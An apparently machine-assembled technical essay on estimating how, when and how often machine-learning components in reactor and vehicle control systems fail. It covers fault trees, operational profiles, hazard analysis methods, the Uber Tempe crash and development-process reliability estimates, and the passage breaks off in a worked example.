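# Predicting how, when and how often machine-learning control systems fail

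## What a failure prediction must contain

A failure prediction for a control system is an estimate of how the system can fail, under what conditions, and how often. Engineers make these estimates before a reactor, aircraft or vehicle enters service, because regulators must decide whether to license a system that has little or no operating history. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines safety risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is. Under that definition, a system is safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates for that use.

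For conventional software, engineers judge whether a program will work from records of how it was developed and from the defects that reviewers and testers found in its code. This evidence is imperfect, and it is much less informative about a learned component, which is a part of a system whose input-output behaviour came from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A learned component is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers that a training program tunes until the outputs match a set of examples. The network's behaviour depends on those tuned numbers, so it can give a wrong answer even if the code that runs it is faultless and the project was well managed. The difficulty is clearest in nuclear instrumentation and control (the sensors, logic and actuators that run a plant and shut it down), because a nuclear risk assessment requires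 a numerical estimate of failure for every component.

### A neural network for a reactor

Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II) was a sodium-cooled test reactor in Idaho. *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Shorthill, Chen and colleagues, Idaho National Laboratory, 2024) describes a neural network that infers the peak temperature at the centre of that reactor's fuel. Its two inputs are the total flow of coolant through the core and the temperature in the upper plenum, where the hot sodium leaves the core. Operators need the inference because obstructions in the fuel bundle limit where thermocouples can go, so they generally cannot measure the fuel temperature.

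The network is part of a larger experimental system for near-autonomous control, and its estimates guide control actions during a partial loss of flow. In this accident, one of the two primary pumps slows down and the core gets less coolant. The remedy is to speed up the other pump. All the data came from simulation. To produce the training set, the researchers ran 125 transients (episodes in which the plant departs from steady operation), varying how far and how fast the failing pump slowed and how much the other one compensated. From fourteen measurements, they kept the two that correlated strongly with fuel temperature. The training transients cover flows from 263 to 488 kilograms per second, plenum temperatures from 488 to 569 °C and fuel temperatures from 606 to 698 °C. An estimate counts as correct if it is within 10 °C of the simulated value.

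### What the risk assessment does with the number

A probabilistic risk assessment calculates how often accidents of a given kind will happen. It begins with initiating events, such as the loss of a pump. An event tree follows each initiating event forward through the plant's defences, with a branch wherever a defence may work or fail. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of one defence to the combinations of component failures that could cause it. The entries at the bottom of the fault tree are called basic events, and the calculation requires a probability for each one.

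Suppose, in round numbers that serve only as an illustration, that a primary pump slows down once every ten years. Two defences stand between that event and damaged fuel. The control function speeds up the other pump, and if it fails, a separate protection system shuts the reactor down. The protection system fails once in 10,000 demands. The control function fails if the second pump does not respond (probability 0.001), if a sensor fails (0.0005), or if the neural network gives a badly wrong temperature (probability $p$). Any one of these three is enough, so they meet at an OR gate, and for small probabilities an OR gate amounts to addition. Fuel damage requires both defences to fail, which is an AND gate, and for independent failures an AND gate means multiplication. The frequency of fuel damage per year is then

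$$F = 0.1 \times (0.001 + 0.0005 + p) \times 0.0001$$

| Network's failure probability $p$ | Control function fails | Fuel damage per year | Network's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0016 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 6% |
| 0.01 | 0.0115 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 87% |
| 0.1 | 0.1015 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 99% |

The results in the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of more than sixty, though the pumps and sensors are the same in both. An analyst who cannot narrow $p$ down further than this range does not know whether the network contributes almost nothing to the result or accounts for nearly all of it.

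Multiplying by 0.0001 is also questionable, because it assumes that the protection system fails independently of the control function. Suppose both use the same plenum thermometer, and in one network failure out of a hundred, the fault that caused the network failure also disables the shutdown signal. With $p$ at 0.01, fuel damage would then happen about 10⁻⁵ times a year, almost ninety times the figure in the table. This is a common cause failure, in which two or more components fail from one shared cause, and it can matter far more than the accuracy of any single component.

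A learned component can raise the accident frequency without failing on demand. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators, describes a system that studies maintenance data on a plant's turbine and decides which maintenance items the operator can drop. Less maintenance could lead to more spurious turbine trips, and so to more reactor trips and more demands on the safety systems. An error in that decision changes the initiating frequency, the 0.1 at the front of the formula, and does not appear among the basic events in a fault tree.

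### A probability over inputs

A failure is an event in which a component or system does not do what its users require of it. A defect is a flaw in requirements, design, code or data that can lead to a failure, but only when something triggers it. Shorthill and colleagues describe the trigger in software as an operating condition that activates the defect. They point out that one function of a program may stop when it loses its connection to a remote service while the others carry on as normal.

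Engineers express how often a component fails in two ways. The probability of failure on demand, $p$, is the chance that the component fails on a single demand drawn from its real conditions of use. It suits functions that are mostly on standby. The failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of time or distance, and suits functions that run continuously. For a standby function, multiplying $p$ by the number of demands per year gives the failures per year. If the plant loses a pump once every ten years and $p$ is 0.01, the network fails about once in a thousand years.

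Both numbers depend on the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs and situations that a system meets in use. For the probability of failure on demand the dependence takes a simple form:

$$p = \sum_{x} P(x)\, f(x)$$

Here $P(x)$ is the chance that a demand brings input $x$, and $f(x)$ equals 1 if the component fails on that input and 0 otherwise. For continuous quantities such as temperature, the sum becomes an integral. The input must include everything that affects the output, so for a program with memory it includes the recent history as well as the latest reading.

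As a simplified example, suppose that 90 percent of demands are mild loss-of-flow events, 9.9 percent are moderate and 0.1 percent are severe. The network fails on none of the mild events, one in a thousand of the moderate ones and half of the severe ones. Then $p$ is 0.099 × 0.001 + 0.001 × 0.5, or about 0.0006, and severe events account for most of it despite their rarity. If the same network is used in a plant with older pumps, where 9 percent of demands are moderate and 1 percent are severe, the probability of failure rises to about 0.005, more than eight times as high. A failure probability therefore depends on both the component and where it is used, and a certificate that gives the probability without the demand profile is incomplete.

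Test results for learned reactor controllers often leave out this second half. *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025) presents a reactor-control model, trained on 100,000 scenarios, that produced no severe failures, defined as a final power more than 10 percent away from the target. The result holds "within the sampled distribution". *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning* (2026) tests a controller for load following, in which a reactor adjusts its output to the needs of the grid. The 48-hour test scenarios were new to the controller but came from the same distribution as its training data, and the researchers acknowledge that this is not a strict test on unfamiliar inputs. Both papers estimate the sum for the $P(x)$ of a simulation campaign. A licensing body needs the sum for the $P(x)$ of a plant, which can differ in the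 rare events that contribute most to the total.

### Can a deterministic program have a failure probability?

A trained network with fixed parameters, like most conventional software, always gives the same output for the same input. Some engineers therefore conclude that assigning such a component a failure probability makes no sense, because on any given input it either always fails or never fails.

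The premise is right, and the formula already includes it, since $f(x)$ is always 0 or 1. The randomness is in $P(x)$, because nobody can say in advance which transient the plant will go through next. A controller that always fails on the same inputs therefore still has a definite probability of failing.

What survives of the objection is a warning about arithmetic. *Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter on software systems with machine-learned parts, contrasts a program with the steel axle of a train. Whether one axle breaks is largely independent of whether another does, so engineers can reason statistically about a structure with spare parts. Copies of a program all fail on the same inputs. In the terms used above, the chance that two versions both fail on a demand is

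$$p_{12} = \sum_{x} P(x)\, f_1(x)\, f_2(x)$$

and this equals the product of the two separate probabilities only if the failing inputs overlap no more than chance would have it. For identical copies that receive the same input, $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the same function and $p_{12}$ is simply $p$. A plant that installs a second copy of a network with a failure probability of 0.01 might hope for 0.0001, and it will still have 0.01.

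Developing components separately does less to prevent shared errors than one would expect. Shorthill and colleagues recall that in 1990 four mathematics programs (MACSYMA, Maple, Mathematica and Reduce) produced the same incorrect results, although different companies had written them in different programming languages. Learned components can also share errors because models that learn from the same data tend to pick up the same misleading correlations, as *Planning for Mistakes* notes.

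Errors also cluster among similar inputs. The textbook's example is an obstacle detector for a driverless train that is right 99.99 percent of the time on average but consistently fails on people in wheelchairs, so the average is no guide to their risk. In a control system, errors can also cluster in time. The EBR-II simulations have 2,000 time steps in 200 seconds, each barely different from the one before. Suppose one step in a million, on average, gives a wrong estimate. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrong estimate in a transient would be about 0.002. If they instead came in runs of 500 steps, the chance would be 0.000004, but the fuel temperature estimate would then be wrong for 50 seconds. The analyst therefore has to define what counts as one demand before quoting any probability. For this network, a whole transient is a more sensible unit than a time step.

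A raw error rate therefore cannot go straight into the fault tree. On the test transients most like its training data, the EBR-II network missed the 10 °C criterion at about 16 percent of time steps. (Shorthill and colleagues were studying a monitor for the network, and treat the network's accuracy as irrelevant to that purpose.) That figure is a share of time steps, taken over a mix of transients that reflects the range of pump speeds and ramp times the researchers chose to simulate. An error of 12 °C in cool fuel also counts the same as an error of 50 °C near a safety limit.

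*Planning for Mistakes* goes further than this section and advises designers to treat mistakes as inevitable and not to count on anticipating their distribution or even their frequency. This is prudent design practice, but the only way to follow it in a risk assessment is to set $p$ to 1 and check whether the rest of the plant is good enough. In the fault tree above, that gives 10⁻⁵ per year, which would be acceptable for only some functions.

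### How, when and how often

"What failures can this system have?" bundles together three questions, and evidence that settles one of them may say nothing about the others.

| Question | Form of the answer | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| How can it fail? | A list of failure modes | Requirements; a description of which part controls what; past incidents and test failures |
| When will it fail? | The conditions under which it fails | Failures recorded with their circumstances; a description of the training data; live checks on sensors and inputs |
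| How often will it fail? | A probability or rate, with its uncertainty | The operational profile; successes and failures on inputs that represent it; demands per year; evidence on failures that occur together |

An analyst can usefully list a control system's failure modes by unsafe control action, a command that leads to a hazard because it is missing, wrong, mistimed or of the wrong duration. If an EBR-II temperature estimate is too low, the operators could fail to speed up the second pump. An estimate that lags behind the true temperature could make the same command come too late, and one that is too high could prompt an unnecessary intervention. The analyst can write this list from the network's role in the plant, without examining the network's internals. The list stays valid after retraining, but it doesn't show which failures are likely.

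The conditions describe the inputs on which $f(x)$ equals 1. The way the researchers trained the EBR-II network suggests two candidate conditions. The first is a more severe pump loss than those in the training data. The researchers built one test set from such losses, with fuel temperatures up to 728 °C against a training maximum of 698 °C. The second is a faulty sensor. They simulated a plenum sensor whose reading drifts upwards by 0.1 °C per second, so that the network receives a combination of flow and temperature that does not match the plant's actual state. Knowing the conditions is useful even if nobody knows how often they arise, because a runtime monitor, a separate check that accepts or rejects the network's outputs during operation, can switch to another method when they do.

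A frequency needs the most data and, unlike the other two answers, a statement of uncertainty. The next input is a matter of chance, but the set of inputs on which the network fails is fixed, though not fully known. More testing reduces the ignorance about that set but not the randomness of the inputs, so an estimate should separate the two by giving a probability of failure and a range around it. The range reflects how much of $f(x)$ has been checked and how well $P(x)$ is known. A probability of 0.001 with a range of 0.0001 to 0.01 supports a different licensing decision from one with a range of 0.0009 to 0.0011, but a fault tree with a single number in each box omits the range.

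### The regulators' statement and its later status

In September 2024 the three regulators wrote that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component", and that this makes it difficult to trust such a component to perform a function with any level of integrity. They suggest that the integrity may have to come from the surrounding architecture, for instance from conventional systems that limit what the learned component can output, or from an independent system reliable enough to manage the consequences of a failure. They do not expect testing alone to solve the problem, because most AI systems have too many internal states.

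The sentence is too strong if read literally. The formula for $p$ already gives a method, which is to draw demands from the operational profile, run the component and count the failures. Engineers lack a way to do this when the profile is uncertain, the acceptable probability is tiny and the tests are few. The paper also has limited authority, since its disclaimer says that it represents neither requirements nor guidance, and it doesn't support the sentence with a survey of candidate methods. Still, the bodies behind the paper would have to accept any failure probability that an applicant offered.

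Idaho National Laboratory's report describes two tools for quantifying software failure. BAHAMAS uses records of the development process, and ORCAS uses the defects that developers find in testing. Both produce probabilities for the basic events of a fault tree. They would replace the cruder practice of giving safety software a bounding value from IEC 61508, the international standard for functional safety. Its strictest grade, SIL 4, corresponds to between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ failures per demand for functions that a plant rarely uses, and to between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour for functions in frequent or continuous use. Shorthill and colleagues consider estimates based on these bounding values overly conservative.

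The Idaho appendix on machine learning takes a different approach to learned components. It assumes that a model's function comes primarily from its training data and that its architecture plays an insignificant role. If this is right, we can learn little about the EBR-II network from counting coding defects, because the same code trained on different data would fail on different inputs. According to the National Academies, the data also specify what a learned component should do, and this specification is always incomplete because no one can collect data for every combination of inputs. The Idaho appendix therefore scores individual predictions by their closeness to the training data, and it describes a conventional reliability value as difficult to quantify for such models.

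There is little sign of change since then. As of 5 November 2026, the NRC's web page on AI in the nuclear industry still presented the 2024 paper and mentioned no revision. The NRC's newer joint project with French and German partners concerns software that processes text, such as written reports of plant events. Dennis (2025) weighed nine options for guidance on AI, including a staff desk guide and new rulemaking, in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, a set of NRC slides from September 2025. The slides also list a contractor's recommendation for guidance on systematic testing that covers rare events. Dennis observed that, until some guidance exists, both applicants and evaluators find it difficult to judge whether an application is complete.

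*Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, July 2026) reports that the reliability of conventional digital systems also remains difficult to quantify, partly because operating experience is limited and partly because failure modes are classified inconsistently. Learned components have both problems and additional ones.

The National Academies committee compares image classifiers with safety-critical software. On ImageNet, a standard benchmark in which a program names the object in a photograph, an error rate of 5 percent counts as excellent. Current requirements and validation techniques for safety-critical software let critical subsystems reach failure rates below 10⁻⁹. The committee considers the gap essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone. The two figures differ by a factor of fifty million,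 but they measure different things. The 5 percent is a share of photographs, and a wrong label is not yet a system failure. The committee gives no unit for the 10⁻⁹, which is presumably per hour, as in IEC 61508.

How much a 5 percent error rate matters depends on the safeguards that back up the component. When $p$ is 0.05 in the illustrative fault tree, fuel damage occurs about 5 × 10⁻⁷ times a year, because the protection system catches nearly all of the network's errors. Without the protection system, the same error rate would lead to fuel damage about once in two hundred years.

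## How learned components fail

The probability $p$ in a fault tree is for one particular failure, such as a fuel temperature estimate that is far too low, so an analyst has to find the possible failures before estimating how often each one happens. In systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), an established method for digital control systems, analysts search for commands that would be dangerous in some situation, even if every part of the system works as intended. Idaho National Laboratory combined STPA with fault trees for nuclear safety systems, which have several redundant channels, and named the result redundancy-guided systems-theoretic hazard analysis (RESHA).

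### From a control diagram to a fault tree

STPA describes a plant as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller (a person or a program) sends commands to the plant and receives feedback from it. The controller chooses commands by applying a decision rule to its process model, which is its internal representation of the plant's state. A command can be unsafe because the decision rule, the process model or the feedback used to form that model is wrong.

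*An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (Bao, Shorthill and colleagues, 2022) divides RESHA into seven steps. The analyst first draws the hardware and the signals that pass between its parts. For the EBR-II temperature network, a simple drawing is a single loop. A flow meter and a thermometer in the upper plenum feed the network, the network passes its estimate to the controller, and the controller sets the speed of the second pump.

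In the second step, the analyst builds a fault tree that contains only hardware failures. Under each digital device, the analyst leaves places for three kinds of cause: a failure of its hardware, of its own software, or of something it depends on.

In the third step, the analyst lists the commands and checks each one against four classes of unsafe control action. The table illustrates this check for the command to speed up the second pump during a partial loss of flow.

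| Class of unsafe control action | What happens at the pump | Estimate that could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | It stays at its old speed while flow falls | Too low throughout |
| Given when not needed | It speeds up in normal operation | Too high |
| Too early, too late or out of order | It speeds up after the fuel has overheated | Too low at first, or lagging |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | It slows down again while the fuel is still hot | Falls too early |

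*LWRS Efforts on Qualitative and Quantitative Risk Assessment of Digital Software Systems* (Chen, Bao and Shorthill, 2024) applies the same classes to a car's automatic emergency braking. The brakes may fail to engage for a car ahead, engage for a squirrel, engage late or engage too weakly.

The temperature network sends no commands. For devices that only process information, Bao and colleagues define four matching classes of unsafe information flow: the information is missing, arrives when it shouldn't, arrives at the wrong time, or has the wrong value. Distinguishing unsafe information from unsafe commands helps to locate the fault. In their drone example, one pressure sensor reports the difference between two pressures by default. If the processor that reads the sensor expects absolute pressure, it can report a false altitude, and the flight controller may then fail to make the drone climb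 when it is near the ground. The flight controller's program is correct, so changing it would not remove the fault.

A fuel temperature estimate that is too low is an information flow with the wrong value, and the same error can delay a command in one transient and prevent it in another. Suppose the controller speeds up the second pump when the estimate reaches 680 °C, and the network's estimate is 18 °C too low. If the fuel heats steadily by 1 °C per second, the controller sends the command 18 seconds late. If the fuel levels off at 695 °C, the estimate stops at 677 °C and the controller never sends the command. A check that rejects impossible temperatures would accept 677 °C, because it is well inside the range of the training data.

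In the fourth step, the analyst adds these software failures to the fault tree. In the fifth, the analyst marks as common cause failures any that could occur in several channels at once because the channels share code. In the sixth, the analyst computes the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that produce the accident. In the pump example, a low estimate and a failure of the protection system form one cut set, but a fault in a plenum thermometer that both systems read could be a cut set on its own. In the last step, the analyst looks for possible triggers of each critical failure and recommends ways to remove them.

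RESHA needs two adjustments for learned components. It treats an information processor as a separate device only if the processor has its own hardware, because a program may hold hundreds of variables and tracing them all would make the analysis unmanageable. Under this rule, a neural network that shares a computer with the control logic would count as part of the controller. It would be better to treat the network as a separate device, since it fails for different reasons. The search for triggers also has to include training. Bao and colleagues trace a device's internal software failures to incomplete design and coding mistakes, but a learned component can also fail because of how it was trained.

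### Causes outside the code

These triggers are hard to find because it is practically impossible to describe in advance the inputs on which a trained model fails, according to *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for the UK nuclear regulator. An analyst can still ask what kinds of cause to look for.

A gap in the training data is a region of possible inputs with few or no examples. The EBR-II training set contained no fuel hotter than 698 °C, so training did not determine the network's output for hotter fuel, though that output may still be right. Shorthill and colleagues ran the network on hotter transients, but their tables are inconsistent. One implies that all 510,000 estimates were within 10 °C of the simulated temperature, and another implies that 108,590 were not.

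Distribution shift occurs when conditions change after training, even if the training data was adequate at first. Adelard lists causes ranging from major changes in plant operation to slow sensor degradation. When Shorthill and colleagues made the plenum thermometer drift during a loss-of-flow transient, about two-thirds of the network's estimates missed the 10 °C criterion, compared with 16 percent on similar transients without drift. Broader training data can make a model more resilient to such changes, though it may reduce accuracy under ordinary conditions.

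A model can also rely on a relationship that holds in its training data only by accident. In the EBR-II simulations, the second pump begins to speed up as soon as the first begins to slow down. The network receives only the current flow and plenum temperature, so what it learned may depend on this immediate response. If the second pump responds late, the same two readings could accompany a different fuel temperature. If the network then underestimates that temperature, it could delay the pump more and take the plant further from the conditions in the training data.

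The training objective may differ from what the plant needs. Training programs commonly minimise the average squared error. Suppose one network is always wrong by 3 °C, and another is wrong by 1 °C on 99.9 percent of inputs but reads 40 °C low on the remaining 0.1 percent. The average squared error is 9 for the first and about 2.6 for the second. Training would favour the second network, although its rare 40 °C errors might prevent the pump from responding.

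An adversarial input makes a model fail even though it differs only slightly from one the model handles correctly. Shorthill and colleagues include adversarial inputs that arise unintentionally among the root causes of model failure, but an attacker can also construct them deliberately. An attacker can alter an image with millions of pixels in far more ways than the EBR-II network's two readings. A deliberate attack also undermines the formula for $p$, because the attacker picks inputs on which $f(x)$ equals 1 and the plant's operating history is therefore no guide to $P(x)$.

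Engineers usually correct a learned component by retraining it, which can introduce new errors. Retraining can change a network's output on any input, even one unrelated to the correction, whereas a programmer who fixes conventional code can often show that the rest of the program is unaffected. Adelard considers it infeasible to predict the effects of retraining for all but the simplest models. Engineers therefore cannot assume that each fix makes the component more reliable.

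Any of these six causes can make a component fail even when its code has no defects. They differ in where the flaw lies and in whether anything could reveal it.

| Cause | Where the flaw lies | What could signal the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in training data | Training data | An input far from all training examples, if a monitor checks for this |
| Distribution shift | Often no flaw at the time of training; the plant or a sensor changed later | A gradual change in the inputs, or sensors that disagree |
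| Accidental correlation | Training data | Often nothing, because inputs and outputs both look normal |
| Wrong training objective | Requirements | Nothing in the average score; a review of the largest errors may help |
| Adversarial input | The model's sensitivity to small changes | Often nothing; an independent sensor may disagree |
| Retraining | The new version of the model | A repeat of all earlier tests before the new version enters service |

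### The Tempe accident

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had developed the driving system and installed it in a Volvo XC90. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the system's data.

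| Seconds before impact | Classification of the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
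| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. It reported no sensor or system failures during the trip.

A trained model presumably produced the wrong classifications, but engineers had chosen the rules for how the car responded to them. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path and instead assumed a typical goal for the new class. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane and that an unknown object would stay where it was. The woman's successive positions showed that she was moving across the road, but the software discarded them each time her classification changed. The engineers had also not given pedestrians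 away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. Even so, the system might have predicted the crossing from her observed speed if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian.

The braking rules caused further delay. The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation requiring braking harder than 7 m/s² or a change in deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. The software then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the human operator to act, but it did not alert her when that second began. Uber told investigators it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. After that second, the rules allowed maximum braking only if it would prevent the collision entirely. Since it would not, the system sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually, 0.2 seconds before impact.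 The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h).

In terms of the four classes, Uber guarded against unnecessary braking, which made late and missing braking more likely. Removing the one-second delay would have helped only a little. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within the jerk limit of 5 m/s³, it would still have hit the pedestrian at 30 to 35 mph. With the 20 m/s³ limit that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph.

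Uber had also arranged for the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking to switch off whenever its driving system was active. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The car's emergency braking prevented the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

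The operator had been looking at her phone, and the NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. The operator was the main safeguard in an emergency, and Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one a few months earlier.

The classifier's error rate would have been a poor guide to the risk of this accident, because the same misclassifications might have done no harm in a car that kept a record of where the object had been. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to allow for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. In Uber's simulation of the accident, a later version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and braked in time. That version had both better classification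 and better rules, so the simulation does not show how much each contributed.

### Two ways to list failure modes

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team goes through a product or process piece by piece and asks how each piece could go wrong. *Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues) applies this method to building a learned model. It divides the process into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback after deployment, and provides a template that lists possible failures and remedies for each step. For example, if data collection takes too long, the model may be trained on data from the wrong season. If the clocks of two sensors disagree, the data will combine readings from different moments.

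The team rates each failure for severity, how often it occurs and how easily someone would detect it, then multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number. The team uses this number to help decide what to fix first. Because the number is a product of ratings, it cannot serve as a probability in a fault tree.

Because the ML FMEA starts from the development process, it is good at finding causes, but the analyst must still work out how each one would affect the plant. For example, if a clock error paired old plenum temperatures with new fuel temperatures in the EBR-II training data, the network's estimates could be wrong whenever temperatures change quickly. The analyst can then use RESHA to trace how a wrong estimate leads to a late pump command.

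Adelard starts from the model's behaviour and calls any unwanted behaviour that can lead to an error a "pathology". It distinguishes pathologies from their causes in the algorithm, data or software, and from their symptoms, the observable signs. Its examples of pathologies include hallucinations (plausible but false outputs), confirmation bias and data drift. At Tempe, the rapidly changing classification was a symptom that a separate check could have caught. Adelard warns that some pathologies have no recognisable symptom, such as when an output is wrong but highly plausible.

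These categories can overlap. Data drift is a change in the inputs, while a hallucination is a kind of output, so a single failure could involve both. Two analysts might then record the same failure differently, which would make their records hard to combine.

### Completeness

The four classes of unsafe control action come closest to a complete list, because they cover whether, when and for how long a controller gives a command. But some cases don't fit neatly. Chen and colleagues put weak braking in the class for commands that stop too soon or last too long, although the problem with weak braking is its force, not its duration. The list of situations in which a command could be unsafe also has no natural end.

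No one can show that either of the other two lists is complete. An auditor can confirm that a team using the ML FMEA examined all eleven steps, but not that it thought of every failure within a step. Adelard does not claim that its list of pathologies is complete. It expects more to emerge as the technology spreads, and calls for research to collect them and turn them into prompts for hazard analysis.

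Incident records can miss hazards that operators know about. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before one hit a pedestrian there. Across all its test sites, the NTSB counted 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. Other vehicles rear-ended the test car in 25 of them and sideswiped it in 8. In the other four, pedestrians vandalised a stopped car twice, one test car hit a bollard, and another hit a parked car after its operator took over. No test car had hit a pedestrian. Yet Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks, so an analyst who asked them could have added that situation to the hazard analysis.

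The Good–Turing estimate is a rough way to judge how much such a record is missing. It puts the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind at about the share of past incidents whose kind has occurred only once. Among Uber's 37 incidents, only the bollard and the parked car meet that description, so the chance is about 5 percent. The estimate assumes that conditions stay the same, and it depends on how finely the analyst sorts the incidents. It does not measure how severe a new kind of incident would be.

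Leaving out a failure mode makes the computed frequency too low, because the probabilities of a control function's separate failure modes add up at the OR gate. Suppose an analyst of the EBR-II network lists only steady low readings, with a probability of 0.001, and overlooks lagging estimates, with a probability of 0.01. In the earlier fault tree, the computed frequency of fuel damage would be 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per year, one-fifth of the true figure of 1.25 × 10⁻⁷. An uncertainty range around the 0.001 would not correct this, because it covers only uncertainty about the probability of steady low readings.

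Pessimistic values for the listed failure modes can offset a mode missing from the list, but the analyst cannot know whether they are pessimistic enough. Testing the component as a whole depends less on the list, since a test can expose a failure that nobody anticipated if the inputs trigger it and the pass criterion counts it as a failure.

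## Estimates from the development process

Engineers can test a component only after it is built, but plant designers need failure probabilities much earlier, while they are still choosing an architecture. At that stage, the only evidence about the software is the plan for developing it. Several methods estimate reliability from this plan or from later records of the work. They assume that careful people who follow a careful procedure leave fewer defects.

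### Integrity and assurance levels

The simplest method is to assign a number by rule. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs). An engineer works out how much risk a safety function must remove, which determines its SIL and a target for how often it may fail. For a rarely used function, the target is between 10⁻³ and 10⁻² failures per demand at SIL 2 and a hundred times lower at SIL 4. Engineers check a hardware design against the target by combining the failure rates of its parts. Software has no comparable rates, so the standard lists development techniques and how strongly it recommends each one at each level. It makes no recommendation at SIL 1 about formal methods, in which engineers write the specification in mathematical notation, but gives them its strongest recommendation at SIL 4.

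Aviation has a similar scheme in DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software. Its levels run from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software whose failure has no effect on safety. Level A has 71 objectives, compared with 26 for Level D. At Level A, testers must show, among other things, that each condition in each decision in the code can change that decision's outcome by itself. DO-178C states that a software level does not imply a failure rate, so meeting Level A does not prove that the software keeps catastrophic failures below about one per billion flight hours, the limit aircraft designers must meet.

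Both standards set the required development work according to the target, but completing that work does not show whether the software meets the target. An analyst who enters 10⁻⁴ in a fault tree because a program complies with SIL 4 is therefore treating a target as a measurement. Finding out whether SIL 4 software fails less than once in 10,000 demands would require counting the failures of many SIL 4 programs in service.

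Compliance is even less informative for a learned component. A typical neural network runs the same multiplications for every input, so a few test inputs can exercise nearly all of its code. Engineers could meet the Level A coverage objective and learn almost nothing about how often the network is wrong.

### From a list of tasks to a probability

BAHAMAS, the Idaho tool that uses development records, calculates the value instead of assigning it by rule. The name stands for "Bayesian and HRA-aided method for the reliability analysis of software". HRA, or human reliability analysis, is a set of techniques for estimating how often people make mistakes at a task. Bao and colleagues designed the tool for projects with little or no test data. It also suits cases where a supplier keeps its code secret but will describe how the code works.

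The analyst first lists the tasks in six stages of development: concept, requirements, design, implementation, testing, and installation and maintenance. Bao and colleagues found nine tasks in the concept stage of one reactor's software, and six of them consisted of writing plans.

Each task then receives a human error probability from THERP, a handbook that covers nuclear plant workers such as control-room crews. THERP has no entries for writing software, so Shorthill and colleagues chose the nearest equivalents.

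| Mistake in a development task | Median probability | What the value describes in THERP |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding a new problem | 0.0001 | A team with about one hour to diagnose an abnormal event |
| Misunderstanding a simpler problem | 0.00001 | A similar team with about a day |
| Leaving something out | 0.003 | The default when no suitable value exists |
| Doing something wrong | 0.003 | The same default |

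Many tasks involve several of these mistakes, and the default values then largely determine the estimate. The analyst adds up the probabilities of all tasks in a stage to get $P(D)$, the probability that people introduced defects during that stage.

Next, the analyst gives credit for reviews. IBM's orthogonal defect classification, a scheme for sorting software defects, lists 21 triggers, which are conditions that bring defects to light. Nine of them, such as side effects and rare situations, apply when people read designs or code. The other twelve, such as heavy workload and restarting, apply to testing. The analyst records the average share of relevant triggers that the reviews covered ($TC$) and the average number of reviews per task ($R$). The probability that a defect of type $i$ survives the stage is

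$$P(\text{type } i \text{ remains}) = P(D)\; G_i\; e^{-4\,TC\,R}$$

where $G_i$ is the share of that type among defects from past projects. The classification has eight types: algorithm, assignment, checking, documentation, function, interface, relationship and timing. If a type never appeared in the records for a stage, a small statistical correction keeps its share slightly above zero.

Finally, a table of past defects gives the probability that each type of defect leads to each class of unsafe control action. A Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with conditional probabilities attached, combines the stages and defect types into one probability for each class. The program repeats the calculation many times with inputs drawn from their uncertainty ranges, so the output is a distribution.

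Here is one path through the method, for conventional code that signals the second EBR-II pump to speed up. The number of tasks, their error probabilities and the review record are invented for illustration. The other two values come from the Idaho data.

| Step | Factor | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Someone makes a mistake in one of five coding tasks (0.01 each) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
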